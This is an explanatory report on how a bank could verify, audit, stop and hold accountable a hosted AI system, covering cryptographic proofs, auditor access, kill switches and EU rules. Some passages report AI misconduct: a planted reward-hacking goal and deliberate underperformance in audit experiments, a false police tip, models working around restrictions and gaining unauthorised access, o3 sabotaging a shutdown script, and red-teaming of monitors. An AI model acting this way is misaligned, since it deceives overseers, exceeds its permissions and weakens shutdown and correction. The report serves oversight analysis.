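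Until recently, these proofs took too long to be practical for large models. *DiFR* (2025) reports that zkLLM, a system from 2024, needed 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. That pass covered about 2,000 tokens, and a vendor can prove a finished answer in one pass, so the proof took about 0.4 seconds per token. *DiFR* also repeats an estimate of 18 days for a 2,000-token answer, but that estimate assumes a separate pass for each token.

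Proving has since become much faster. *Sable* (2026) describes a system that proves the output of a model with 32 billion parameters in what works out at about 0.015 to 0.025 seconds per token. Per parameter, this is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM, although some of the gain comes from a better processor. Sable does not yet have the zero-knowledge property, so a vendor could not rely on it to keep the model secret. A rival system, FlashProve, has this property and is similarly fast on a larger model. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) puts the proving time of published systems at between 0.02 and 0.9 seconds per token. Where developers also timed the model without a proof, proving took roughly 10 to 1,000 times as long as running the model alone.

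At 0.02 seconds per token, a loan application of 1,000 tokens would take 20 seconds to prove. For 200,000 applications a day, the vendor would need about 46 processors running around the clock just to produce the proofs, and more if its model had over 32 billion parameters.

Sampling makes this practical. The vendor commits to all of the day's answers, and the bank then picks 1% of them at random for the vendor to prove. One processor could produce those proofs in about 11 hours. If the wrong model had answered 2,000 of the 200,000 applications, the sample would almost certainly include some of them. If it had answered only 20, the sample would have an 82% chance of missing them all. The bank must pick the sample after the vendor commits, because a vendor that knew the sample in advance could use the right model for those applications alone.

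Researchers also sample within a single answer. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) has the vendor commit to the result of every layer of the model but prove only some of the layers. The researchers ran their largest test, on a model with 70 billion parameters, once. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that needs even less computation. The vendor puts all the intermediate values of a calculation into a tree of fingerprints and reveals those along a sampled path. Committing to one calculation by a model with 7 billion parameters took 5.8 milliseconds, while proving it in full with zkLLM took 388 seconds. The guarantee is weaker than that of a full proof because the check can miss an error elsewhere in the calculation, and the vendor has to reveal some of the model's parameters.

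*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey published before the fastest of these systems, calls proof software for language models "early-stage infrastructure". Costs have since dropped, but a bank still could not buy such proofs as a routine part of a hosted service.

| Method | What it proves | Does the vendor have to cooperate? | Cost | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitments | Nobody has changed the recorded entries since the vendor published the fingerprint | Yes | Milliseconds per request | Mature in other fields; a proposal for vendors' internal logs |
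| Statistical tests | The answers probably do not come from the promised model, or the service has changed | No, but most tests need a copy of the model or trusted sample answers | About 80 to 400 requests per audit; under $1 a year to watch a cheap service for changes | Usable now, with false alarms and blind spots |
| Hardware attestation | A genuine chip loaded software with a known fingerprint | Yes | About 1 to 3% of capacity if well configured | In commercial use, but vulnerable to physical attack |
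| Zero-knowledge proofs | The model behind a published commitment produced this output from this input | Yes | About 0.02 to 0.9 seconds of computing per token | Research systems and early products |

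## What do independent auditors get to see?

Statistical and cryptographic checks can test specific claims by a vendor, such as which model answered a request. Independent auditors can ask broader questions if the vendor gives them access to the system, its documents and the vendor's staff. So far, vendors have mostly given this access on terms they negotiated themselves, and those terms affect what the auditor learns and what everyone else is told.

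### Findings that need more than inputs and outputs

Casper and colleagues argue that a rigorous audit needs both white-box access, which is access to the model itself, and outside-the-box access, which includes the vendor's documents and staff. An auditor who has the model can calculate how small changes to an input would shift the output, and use this to search for inputs that make the system fail. Without the model, the auditor has to search largely by trial and error. An auditor who has the model can also retrain it briefly, which can bring out abilities that ordinary questions miss. Documents and staff can reveal problems the vendor already knows about.

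The table applies this to the bank's loan scores.

| Question | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|
| Does the score change if only the applicant's name changes? | Black-box access |
| Is there wording that raises almost any applicant's score? | Black-box access for a rough search, the model itself for a thorough one |
| Does the model work out applicants' ethnicity from other details? | The model's internals |
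| Did the model see the auditor's test applications during training? | The training data |
| When does a smaller model score applicants? | The router's settings and records |
| Did anyone know of a fault before launch? | Internal test reports, messages and interviews |

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes that black-box audits do not depend on how a system works inside, so the bank could give two vendors' systems the same test and compare the results. These audits also carry less risk for the vendor.

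### Experiments with different levels of access

In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported an experiment in which they gave a model a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it within three days. The goal was to get high scores from the automated graders used in its training, even through odd habits such as adding chocolate to recipes where it did not belong. The three teams with access to the model and its training data found the goal, while the fourth, which could only send prompts, did not. Because that team lacked both the model and the data, the experiment does not show which mattered more.

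The UK's AI Security Institute reported a harder test that December. One team prepared five models, some of which deliberately did badly under certain conditions, and a second team tried to identify those models. Black-box methods failed when a model imitated a weaker one well. Examining the models' internals looked more promising but was unreliable. Retraining worked best, because a single correct demonstration was enough to make the underperforming models show their full ability. However, it sometimes improved the honest models too, so an auditor could mistake an honest model for one that was deliberately underperforming.

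Deeper access to a model may be worth little to an auditor who cannot use it well. AuditBench, a 2026 set of 56 models in which researchers planted hidden behaviours, gives some support for this. The auditor was an AI agent, and it did best with tools that only sent the model varied prompts. Some tools for examining the model's internals worked well on their own but did not help the agent much.

All three experiments involved planting a fault in a model and then looking for it there. None tested whether an auditor can find a fault in a router or an output filter.

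### Why vendors refuse, and what might persuade them

A vendor that opens its system risks its trade secrets. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives computing and training information as examples of what the company considers commercially sensitive, and adds that malicious actors could use some of its safety information. A vendor also cannot recall a stolen copy of a model. Attackers target auditors too. METR, a US nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reports on its *Updates* page that it had two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

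Customers' privacy is a third obstacle, because the most informative records contain real people's requests. The bank's vendor could not reasonably let an outside auditor read other banks' loan applications.

Casper and colleagues propose several ways to reduce these risks. The auditor can sign a confidentiality agreement, run analyses through an interface that does not allow copying, or work on the vendor's premises under supervision. In the bank's case, the auditor might sit in the vendor's office, use one of its computers and take notes away only after they have been checked for secrets. Privacy is easier to protect if the auditor looks only at invented applications or, with the bank's permission, at the bank's own requests.

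When an auditor's access is supervised, the vendor can see what the auditor looks at. It might then fix only the faults in that part of the system, or guess which questions will come next.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic are the best-documented example of deeper access. They cover catastrophic risks from advanced AI rather than credit scores, but an auditor of the bank's vendor would have to settle the same questions about access and publication.

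For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR unredacted drafts, answered its written questions and let it interview staff. METR judged that the redactions in the public version were justified on balance. In a review of a later report, published in May 2026, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had miscounted a survey answer. METR also wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the report's conclusion if it had seen only the evidence presented there.

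Auditors can also test safeguards that outsiders cannot test by querying the public product. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new weaknesses. METR and another group, Redwood Research, each sent an employee to do the same at OpenAI that autumn, with a similar result.

METR had much less access for its October 2026 review. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could redact or veto their review, but it redacted nothing, and they changed none of their conclusions. Their best guess, like Anthropic's, was that the risk of catastrophic harm from models acting against their developers' intentions was low as of July. They thought this was mainly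 because the models were not yet capable enough, and they called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

The internal report contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. These examples led Jurkovic and colleagues to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". The team then assessed whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees, and examined internal data on test results, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. But METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or its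 unreleased models, as Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up its competitors. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

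The private evidence affected METR's findings. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. The public version stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but concluded that the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

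In both autumn reviews, METR accepted Anthropic's overall conclusion about risk but found the private evidence less reassuring than the public account, a difference that an auditor who had read only the public reports would have missed.

Readers still have to take METR's judgement largely on trust. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and other researchers cannot propose a better one without seeing it. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody can develop safety standards by relying on opaque judgement. She also thinks talk of "auditing" is premature, because the companies do not yet make standardised claims about risk that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute. A bank's auditor has an easier task in that respect, because they can check a claim such as "this version of the model scored every application"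 against records.

### What OpenAI's auditors may publish

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the terms at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, with access to selected unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems. METR will examine a single large training run and can choose what to investigate within it.

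OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect what readers can judge.

Another condition is that Apollo may publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer at the bank's vendor mentioned that the router had been sending loan applications to the wrong model for a month. Under terms like Apollo's, an auditor who could not find this in the records would need the vendor's confirmation to publish it. If the vendor declined, the auditor could report the refusal and how it limited the conclusions, but not what the engineer had said.

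Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements and the choice of assessors, but considers them a retreat from the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. He also thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

### The White House Accord

The US government has encouraged such arrangements without making them compulsory. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes a one-page pact that President Trump called "morally binding". The pact provides for a company team to monitor risks, internal controls, outside auditors or evaluators, and oversight by an independent committee of the board. It refers vaguely to future laws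 or regulations.

The Accord had no dates until 3 December, when the White House published a list. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim to" hold a meeting of the board committee. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could therefore meet the 31 December deadline for hiring an auditor before that auditor has seen anything.

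The Accord does not specify what the auditors may see, what qualifications they need or whether they must publish their findings, and it sets no penalty for a company that breaks its promises. Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The board might settle some of these points. The bank would probably learn little about its loan scores from even a thorough audit under the Accord, which is mainly about the safety of advanced models.

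Critics include firms that sell audits. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. An auditor might have helped design the controls it is judging, or might agree to a scope that leaves out the largest risks. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts of interest and independent review of auditors' work. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) calls for "rules for people like me" in its headline and argues that a credible market would protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones.

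Such rules would benefit these firms by bringing them customers and keeping out cheaper rivals. Desai's article discloses that Schellman sells accredited AI assessments. Still, anyone can read the one-page Accord and confirm the gaps she describes. The concern about conflicts is also realistic, since Anthropic is working with the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator, and Accenture also helps other companies adopt Anthropic's models.

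### Who pays the auditor, and who checks the work

In financial auditing, the company under audit normally chooses and pays the auditor. This arrangement failed in 2001, when the energy company Enron collapsed after hiding large debts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned $25 million from Enron the previous year for the audit and $27 million for other work. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. US companies still pay their auditors, but a committee of independent directors, rather than the managers, now hires them. The Act bars auditors from selling many other services to companies they audit, and requires the partner leading an audit to hand it over to another partner after five years. It also makes it illegal for a company's officers to mislead the auditor. British law goes further and gives auditors the right to see a company's books at any time.

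Sarbanes-Oxley also created a public board that inspects audit firms. Its inspectors select audits and check whether the auditor had enough evidence for its opinion. They found that the auditor did not in 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023 and 39% in 2024. They deliberately pick many of the riskier audits, so these figures probably overstate the problem across the profession. Investors can't tell a poorly supported opinion from a well-supported one, so without the inspections hardly anyone would know about these failures. The Accord has no equivalent inspections.

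An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much the terms of an auditor's job can affect what the auditor reports. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and many auditors reported readings just below the legal limit when the true levels were higher. Economists studied 473 factories. For some of them, they assigned auditors at random, paid the auditors from a central fund, and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements. False reports of compliance fell by about 80%, and the factories cut their pollution. Because the economists changed several things at once, the result does not isolate the effect of who pays.

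METR took no payment from Anthropic for its assessment, although it accepted free use of Anthropic's models. It raised about $71 million in funding commitments over six months of 2026. Taking no payment removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but METR still needs the companies' permission to do this work, and a company that dislikes a review can refuse the next one.

### New York City's hiring-software law

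New York City requires some audits but enforces the requirement weakly. Since July 2023, employers there may use certain software to screen job applicants or employees seeking promotion only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the software. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation.

The audit is narrow. The auditor calculates how often the software selects people of each sex and each racial or ethnic group, then divides each group's rate by the highest rate. If the software selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the software. The city's rules exclude auditors who helped build the software or have a financial interest in it, but auditors need no licence and no public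 body inspects their work.

Researchers from Cornell University, Consumer Reports and the research institute Data & Society had 155 students check 391 employers. They found audit results for only 18 of them, and notices to applicants for 13. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because the rules cover only software that largely replaces human judgement, and each employer decides whether its own software fits that description. An outsider cannot tell an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the law.

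In a related study, the researchers interviewed 16 people working on these audits. Auditors said they had great difficulty getting data from employers and software vendors. Some also had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it because the numbers were bad. Withholding an audit can make sense for an employer, since publishing evidence of bias could lead to a discrimination lawsuit, while not publishing risks a small fine that the city may never impose.

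The New York State Comptroller examined the city's enforcement in a report published in December 2025. The responsible city department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two about such software in two years. The comptroller's staff placed test calls to the city's hotline, and three-quarters never reached the right department. The department had also reviewed 32 companies itself and found one problem. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations.

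## Who can stop a hosted system, and what does stopping it achieve?

Auditors usually report weeks or months after the events they examine. If the hosted system starts sending bad orders, somebody has to stop it within seconds or minutes. The bank, the vendor and a public authority can each stop it, but at very different speeds. Stopping it only prevents further harm, and nobody will do so until they notice something is wrong.

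### Kill functionality

RTS 6 requires a trading firm to have "kill functionality", an emergency measure that lets it immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at any or all of the exchanges it uses. This covers orders from individual traders, trading desks and clients. The firm's compliance staff must have access to the kill functionality or be able to contact, at any time, someone who does.

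Large firms often run separate systems for shares, bonds and other products. According to ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017), they do not have to connect all these systems to a single button. A firm may combine switches with procedures, as long as one decision can immediately withdraw all its orders or any subset of them. A bank with three trading systems could have three buttons if staff press all three when the head of risk tells them to. The bank could also withdraw only the hosted system's orders and leave those of its human traders in place.

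Cancelling orders does not undo completed trades. Suppose the hosted system has split the client's sale into 40 orders of 500 shares. When the bank intervenes, 24 orders have gone through, selling 12,000 shares, three are waiting at the exchange, and the system has not yet sent the other 13. Kill functionality cancels the three waiting orders, except any that a buyer takes before the cancellation arrives. The bank must also switch the algorithm off, because a system still set to sell everything by the close might replace the cancelled orders and send the other 13. Exchanges can sometimes cancel completed trades at clearly wrong prices, but a firm cannot count on it. After Knight Capital's accident in 2012, they did so for only six of the affected stocks.

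An abrupt stop can also do harm. A firm that has just bought shares may be about to sell futures to protect itself if the shares fall, and a stop between the two trades leaves it exposed. RTS 6 therefore requires firms to be able to shut an algorithm down without creating disorderly trading conditions. They must have a policy on when to use kill functionality and a plan for managing any remaining orders and positions, and they must test these arrangements every year. The bank might plan for a human trader to sell the client's remaining 8,000 shares.

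EU rules also require exchanges to be able to cancel a member's orders, for instance when the member's own systems cannot. The bank therefore has a backup if its own software fails.

### How much can happen in five seconds

RTS 6 requires a firm's monitoring system to generate an alert within five seconds of the triggering event. Both the trader in charge and a risk team independent of that trader must monitor trading in real time. ESMA notes that, in response, a firm might stop using an algorithm for one financial instrument, market or client, stop using it altogether, or use its kill functionality.

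If the hosted system gets stuck in a loop and sends 20 orders a second, each to sell 500 shares at €50, it adds €500,000 of orders every second, or €2.5 million in five seconds.

| What stops the orders | Time since the fault began | Orders sent | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system disables itself after 50 orders | 2.5 seconds | 50 | €1.25 million |
| Staff react the instant an alert appears | 5 seconds | 100 | €2.5 million |
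| Staff react 30 seconds after the alert | 35 seconds | 700 | €17.5 million |
| Staff miss the alert and notice after ten minutes | 600 seconds | 12,000 | €300 million |

The throttle in the first row, which RTS 6 requires, is the only stop in the table that works without a person. In the other rows, the outcome depends mostly on how fast staff react, and RTS 6 sets no limit in seconds for their reaction. In May 2022, a Citigroup desk received hundreds of alerts and escalated none of them.

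The five seconds also start only when the triggering event occurs, and a badly timed order that looks normal may never trigger an alert.

### A false tip that nobody noticed for ten weeks

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic had told the model to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions banned logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. The model came across a page about the murder and wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description.

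Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days later, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). It told the police nine days after that. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the tip did little harm because the police website marked it as spam and nobody forwarded it to investigators. The police still called the delay "unacceptable".

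A stop button would have made no difference, since the test had presumably ended long before anyone knew there was a problem. Problems are easier to detect in trading, where the exchange reports each completed trade to the firm and software can compare the numbers with preset limits. A plausible message in a web form breaks no numerical limit, and in this case the recipients weren't reading it.

The tip was one of several cases that Anthropic disclosed on 9 October. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four categories. Models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged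 to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases it found had minimal impact.

Another incident took even longer to come to light. During some cybersecurity tests, a configuration mistake connected Claude models to the open internet, although they had been told they were in a simulation without internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic found three by searching about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of what a model wrote and did. The fourth, from January 2026, was in a set of transcripts that the search missed. Anthropic found that set only in August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first pass flagged, and found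 no other case as serious.

Anthropic had the records it needed in both cases, but nobody looked at the right ones for months. A log gives someone a chance to stop a system only if software or people check the log while the system is still running.

After these discoveries, Anthropic cut off live web access in its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. The company's condition for restoring access, quoted in Bot Mutiny, is that monitoring must "reliably catch behaviors like these". The bank could likewise let the hosted system take only actions that the bank's own monitoring covers.

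### What the AI Act requires

From December 2027, the bank's loan scorer will also need a way to be stopped. Under Article 14 of the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to bring it to a halt in a safe state with a "stop" button or a similar procedure. The bank must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

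The Act does not define a safe state, and the right one depends on the task. If the loan scorer halts halfway through a batch of applications, the remaining applicants could wait for a loan officer. It would be much worse if the bank's software treated each missing score as zero and refused them all.

Unlike RTS 6, Article 14 does not set a time limit for alerts or require the system to disable itself after repeated actions. A stop button that is part of the vendor's product also works only if the vendor's software responds to it. Article 14 does not cover the bank's share orders, because they are not a high-risk use.

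### When the bank cuts the connection

The bank can usually act fastest. ESMA expects outsourcing arrangements to let a firm suspend or terminate algorithmic trading "without dependence on the third-party provider's consent or intervention". The bank can meet this expectation fairly easily, because its own trading software sends the orders to the exchange and can start refusing all new instructions from the hosted system within seconds. If the vendor's software sent orders straight to the exchange, the bank might have to ask the exchange or a broker to block them.

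The bank can stop using the system for loan scores by no longer sending it applications. It should also revoke the system's credentials, the passwords and digital keys that let it use other services in the bank's name.

Some of what the system has started continues after the bank cuts the connection. Orders already at the exchange remain there until the bank cancels them, although some exchanges automatically cancel a member's orders if its connection drops. On the vendor's servers, sub-agents may keep working on a request they have started, and a task scheduled for 17:00 may still run. If that task uses an email account whose password the bank forgot to revoke, it can still send emails. Some digital keys also keep working until they expire, perhaps an hour later. The bank therefore needs an up-to-date list of every credential it has given the system.

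The vendor's other customers notice nothing, and if the fault is in the model rather than the bank's settings, it may still be affecting them.

### When the vendor suspends the service

Only the vendor can directly stop what is running on its own servers. It can suspend one customer's account, one tool, one model or the whole service. The suspension itself may take minutes, but the vendor first has to notice the fault and decide that it is serious enough to act on. The vendor can notice some faults more easily than the bank can, because it can see a pattern across many customers where each customer would see only a single odd result.

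A vendor can also cut off a customer for reasons unrelated to safety. In June 2025, the coding company Windsurf said Anthropic had given it less than five days' notice before withdrawing most of its direct access to Claude models. Anthropic's competitor OpenAI was reportedly planning to buy Windsurf at the time.

A suspension by the vendor does not cancel the bank's orders at the exchange, and it may not reach every copy of the model. Several vendors also sell their models through cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft, which may have to suspend their copies separately. A vendor cannot switch off copies that people have downloaded to their own computers. If the vendor suspends one model but its router sends the bank's requests to another, the bank will keep receiving scores and may not notice the change.

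### When an authority orders withdrawal

An authority is usually slowest, because it has to investigate first. Under the AI Act, an authority that finds that a high-risk system breaks the rules must set the company responsible a deadline of at most 15 working days to correct, withdraw or recall it. In those three weeks, a system that scores 200,000 applications a day could score about 4.2 million. If the company does not act, the authority can restrict or ban the system in its own country. For a bank's loan scorer, this authority is normally the national financial supervisor.

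The Act requires providers and banks to act without waiting for the authority to step in. A provider that has reason to think its system breaks the rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. A bank that has reason to think its use of the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights must suspend that use and inform the provider and the authority.

Withdrawal prevents further supply of a system, while recall includes disabling it for existing customers. These definitions suit physical products better than hosted systems, because a vendor supplies a hosted system again with every request. If withdrawal applies only to new customers, the bank could keep using a withdrawn loan scorer until the authority also orders a recall.

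For the share orders, the supervisor has separate powers under MiFID II. It can order a firm to stop a practice that breaks the law, temporarily or permanently.

Authorities can sometimes stop a hosted system quickly. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data with immediate effect. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy almost at once and restored it four weeks later, after making changes. The order did not affect users in other countries, and some Italians got around the block with software that hid their location. Microsoft's Bing, which used an OpenAI model, remained available in Italy. The authority relied on data protection law, and nobody has yet tested the AI Act's procedure for high-risk systems.

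### Stops that depend on the model

If a stop is only an instruction to the model, the model may not follow it. According to Fortune, Anthropic described most of the behaviours in its October report as forms of "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it cannot complete a task as given.

In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct meant to guide the development of its models from 2027, according to Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*. The draft would require models to accept being shut down, and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. At publication, Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, so there was no evidence of how well models would follow it.

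In 2025, Palisade Research gave OpenAI's o3 model a series of maths problems and warned it that a script would shut the computer down before it had finished. It also instructed o3 to allow the shutdown, but o3 sabotaged the script in 7 of 100 runs. The result gives some reason for caution, even though the situation was artificial and o3 is now an old model. But o3 could interfere only because the script was on a computer it controlled. The hosted system can't reach the bank's trading software, so the bank can block the system's orders whether or not the model cooperates.

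### The cost of stopping

Even a bank that can stop the system in seconds may hesitate, because it still has customers to serve. If it suspended the loan scorer for a day and gave all 200,000 applications to loan officers, it would need about 8,300 officers, assuming each can assess 24 applications a day.

The bank therefore needs a fallback. It could keep an older scoring formula on its own computers, sign up a second vendor, or let less urgent applications wait. It also has to test and maintain the fallback. Otherwise, it might discover only after the hosted system stops that a formula nobody has used for two years doesn't work with the current application form.

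A suspension by the vendor is more disruptive because it can affect every customer at once. OpenAI's outage on 10 June 2025 shows what this might be like. A routine update disconnected many of the company's servers from the network, and ChatGPT and its service for businesses had problems for more than ten hours. Customers with a second vendor could switch, but if thousands of firms switch at once, the second vendor may not have enough capacity.

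In trading, a suspension could also hurt investors who have never used the vendor. If one hosted system placed orders for 30 banks and the vendor suspended it while share prices were falling, all 30 banks' buy orders could disappear together, and with fewer buyers, prices could fall further. RTS 6 requires each firm to plan for losing an external supplier and to test that plan. But each bank might correctly conclude that its own withdrawal would do no damage, without considering that the other 29 would withdraw at the same time.

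A good fallback also makes it easier to act on weak evidence. Suppose a real fault would cost the bank €2 million if nobody stopped the system, and stopping it would prevent the whole loss but cost €50,000 in lost business. Stopping is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a real fault is above 2.5%. If a fallback reduces the cost of stopping to €5,000, the threshold falls to 0.25%, and the bank can afford to stop the system for many more false alarms.

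## Who is responsible when the vendor runs the system?

The bank can stop using the hosted system without asking the vendor. It has good reason to, because EU trading law holds it responsible for what the system does with its clients' orders. The vendor has duties under other laws, but how much they help the bank depends largely on its contract with the vendor.

### The firm that trades is responsible

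Under Article 4 of RTS 6, an investment firm remains fully responsible for its obligations when it buys or outsources its trading software or hardware. It must also have enough knowledge and documentation of that software to meet those obligations. ESMA applied the rule to several arrangements in its 2026 briefing.

When a firm uses another company's algorithm, as the bank does, the firm alone is responsible for it. The firm must understand and control how the algorithm is designed, tested and run, and its contract with the vendor must give it enough information to show its supervisor that it complies.

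If an asset manager's algorithm generates an order to sell 20,000 shares and passes it to the bank to execute, the bank still counts as trading algorithmically. If the asset manager is also an investment firm that trades algorithmically, both must comply with RTS 6. Their contract should settle who tests, monitors and keeps records, but it cannot transfer either firm's responsibility to the other.

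If a non-EU company that is not authorised as an investment firm in the EU supplies the algorithm, the EU firm using it is solely responsible. Most AI vendors would be in a similar position wherever they are based, because they are not investment firms. A securities supervisor can therefore penalise only the firm using the hosted system for the orders it places.

This is convenient for supervisors, who always have an authorised firm they can hold to account, but it is harder for the bank. ESMA expects a firm to be able to explain how AI affects its algorithms' decisions, which even the vendor could not fully do. The bank could probably explain only which data the system receives, which parts of an order it sets, and how it behaved in tests.

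### A promise in place of control

ESMA accepts that a firm may be unable to meet every requirement for a system it does not control. For technical requirements the firm cannot meet itself, ESMA lets it rely on a contract in which the provider "commits to ensure" that the system complies with the law, but the firm is still ultimately responsible.

RTS 6 requires new tests after a material change, but the bank cannot see when the vendor retrains the router. The vendor could promise to run those tests. If it broke the promise and the system then disrupted the market, the supervisor could fine the bank, and the bank would have to sue the vendor.

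The bank might not recover much by suing. OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard business terms have generally capped liability at roughly what the customer paid in the previous twelve months. If the bank pays its vendor €2 million a year and a faulty update costs it €40 million, it could recover about 5% of the loss under such a cap. The vendor would lose business if the failure became known, but the contract gives it only a weak incentive to keep its promise.

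The bank can rely on the vendor's word about how the system works internally, but ESMA expects firms to help set the limits in pre-trade controls, such as the maximum order size, rather than leave them entirely to the provider. The limits should reflect the risk the firm is willing to take, and even a firm that outsources its whole risk management function needs someone in-house to contribute to them.

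A British case suggests that supervisors will punish a firm that relies too heavily on a supplier's word. In April 2018, TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer platform built by SABIS, a company in the same banking group. Many customers could not use their accounts properly, and TSB did not return to normal until December. The FCA and the PRA fined the bank £48.65 million in 2022. The next year, the PRA fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620 because he had not done enough to make sure that SABIS was ready. SABIS had given a written assurance, which TSB did not challenge enough.

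The TSB case shows that the duty can bind a firm even when a supplier does the work, although TSB's platform was neither a trading algorithm nor an AI system. But TSB could probably have got more evidence by asking its sister company, whereas an AI vendor may refuse a bank's request for its router's records. The bank might then be able to comply only by not using the system.

### Lending a market connection

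Trading law has stricter rules for firms that let clients use their connection to an exchange, an arrangement called direct electronic access. The client decides what to trade, and its orders reach the exchange under the firm's identity.

The provider is responsible for making sure its clients follow MiFID II and the exchange's rules. If a client is an authorised investment firm, it is also responsible and has its own supervisor. Otherwise, the provider is solely responsible. Before accepting a client, the provider must check that the client can meet the requirements.

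The provider must also monitor every client's orders in real time and apply its own pre-trade controls to them. According to ESMA, these controls must be separate from any the client has. The provider may buy the software from another company or use the exchange's, but only the provider may set or change the limits, which it bases on each client's credit and risk.

Separate controls are useful because one can work when the other fails. If the client's control misses one bad order in 100, and the provider's control independently misses one in 100, both will miss only one in 10,000. The benefit is much smaller if both depend on the same faulty data, such as the missing prices that caused errors in Citigroup's systems in 2022.

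The hosted system's vendor is not the bank's client, so these rules do not apply between them. The bank can still copy the arrangement by treating the system as an outside trader that uses the bank's connection, with limits that the vendor cannot change. That makes it fairly realistic for the bank to be responsible for the system's share orders, but limits help much less with the system's loan scores.

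### US guidance on models the bank cannot inspect

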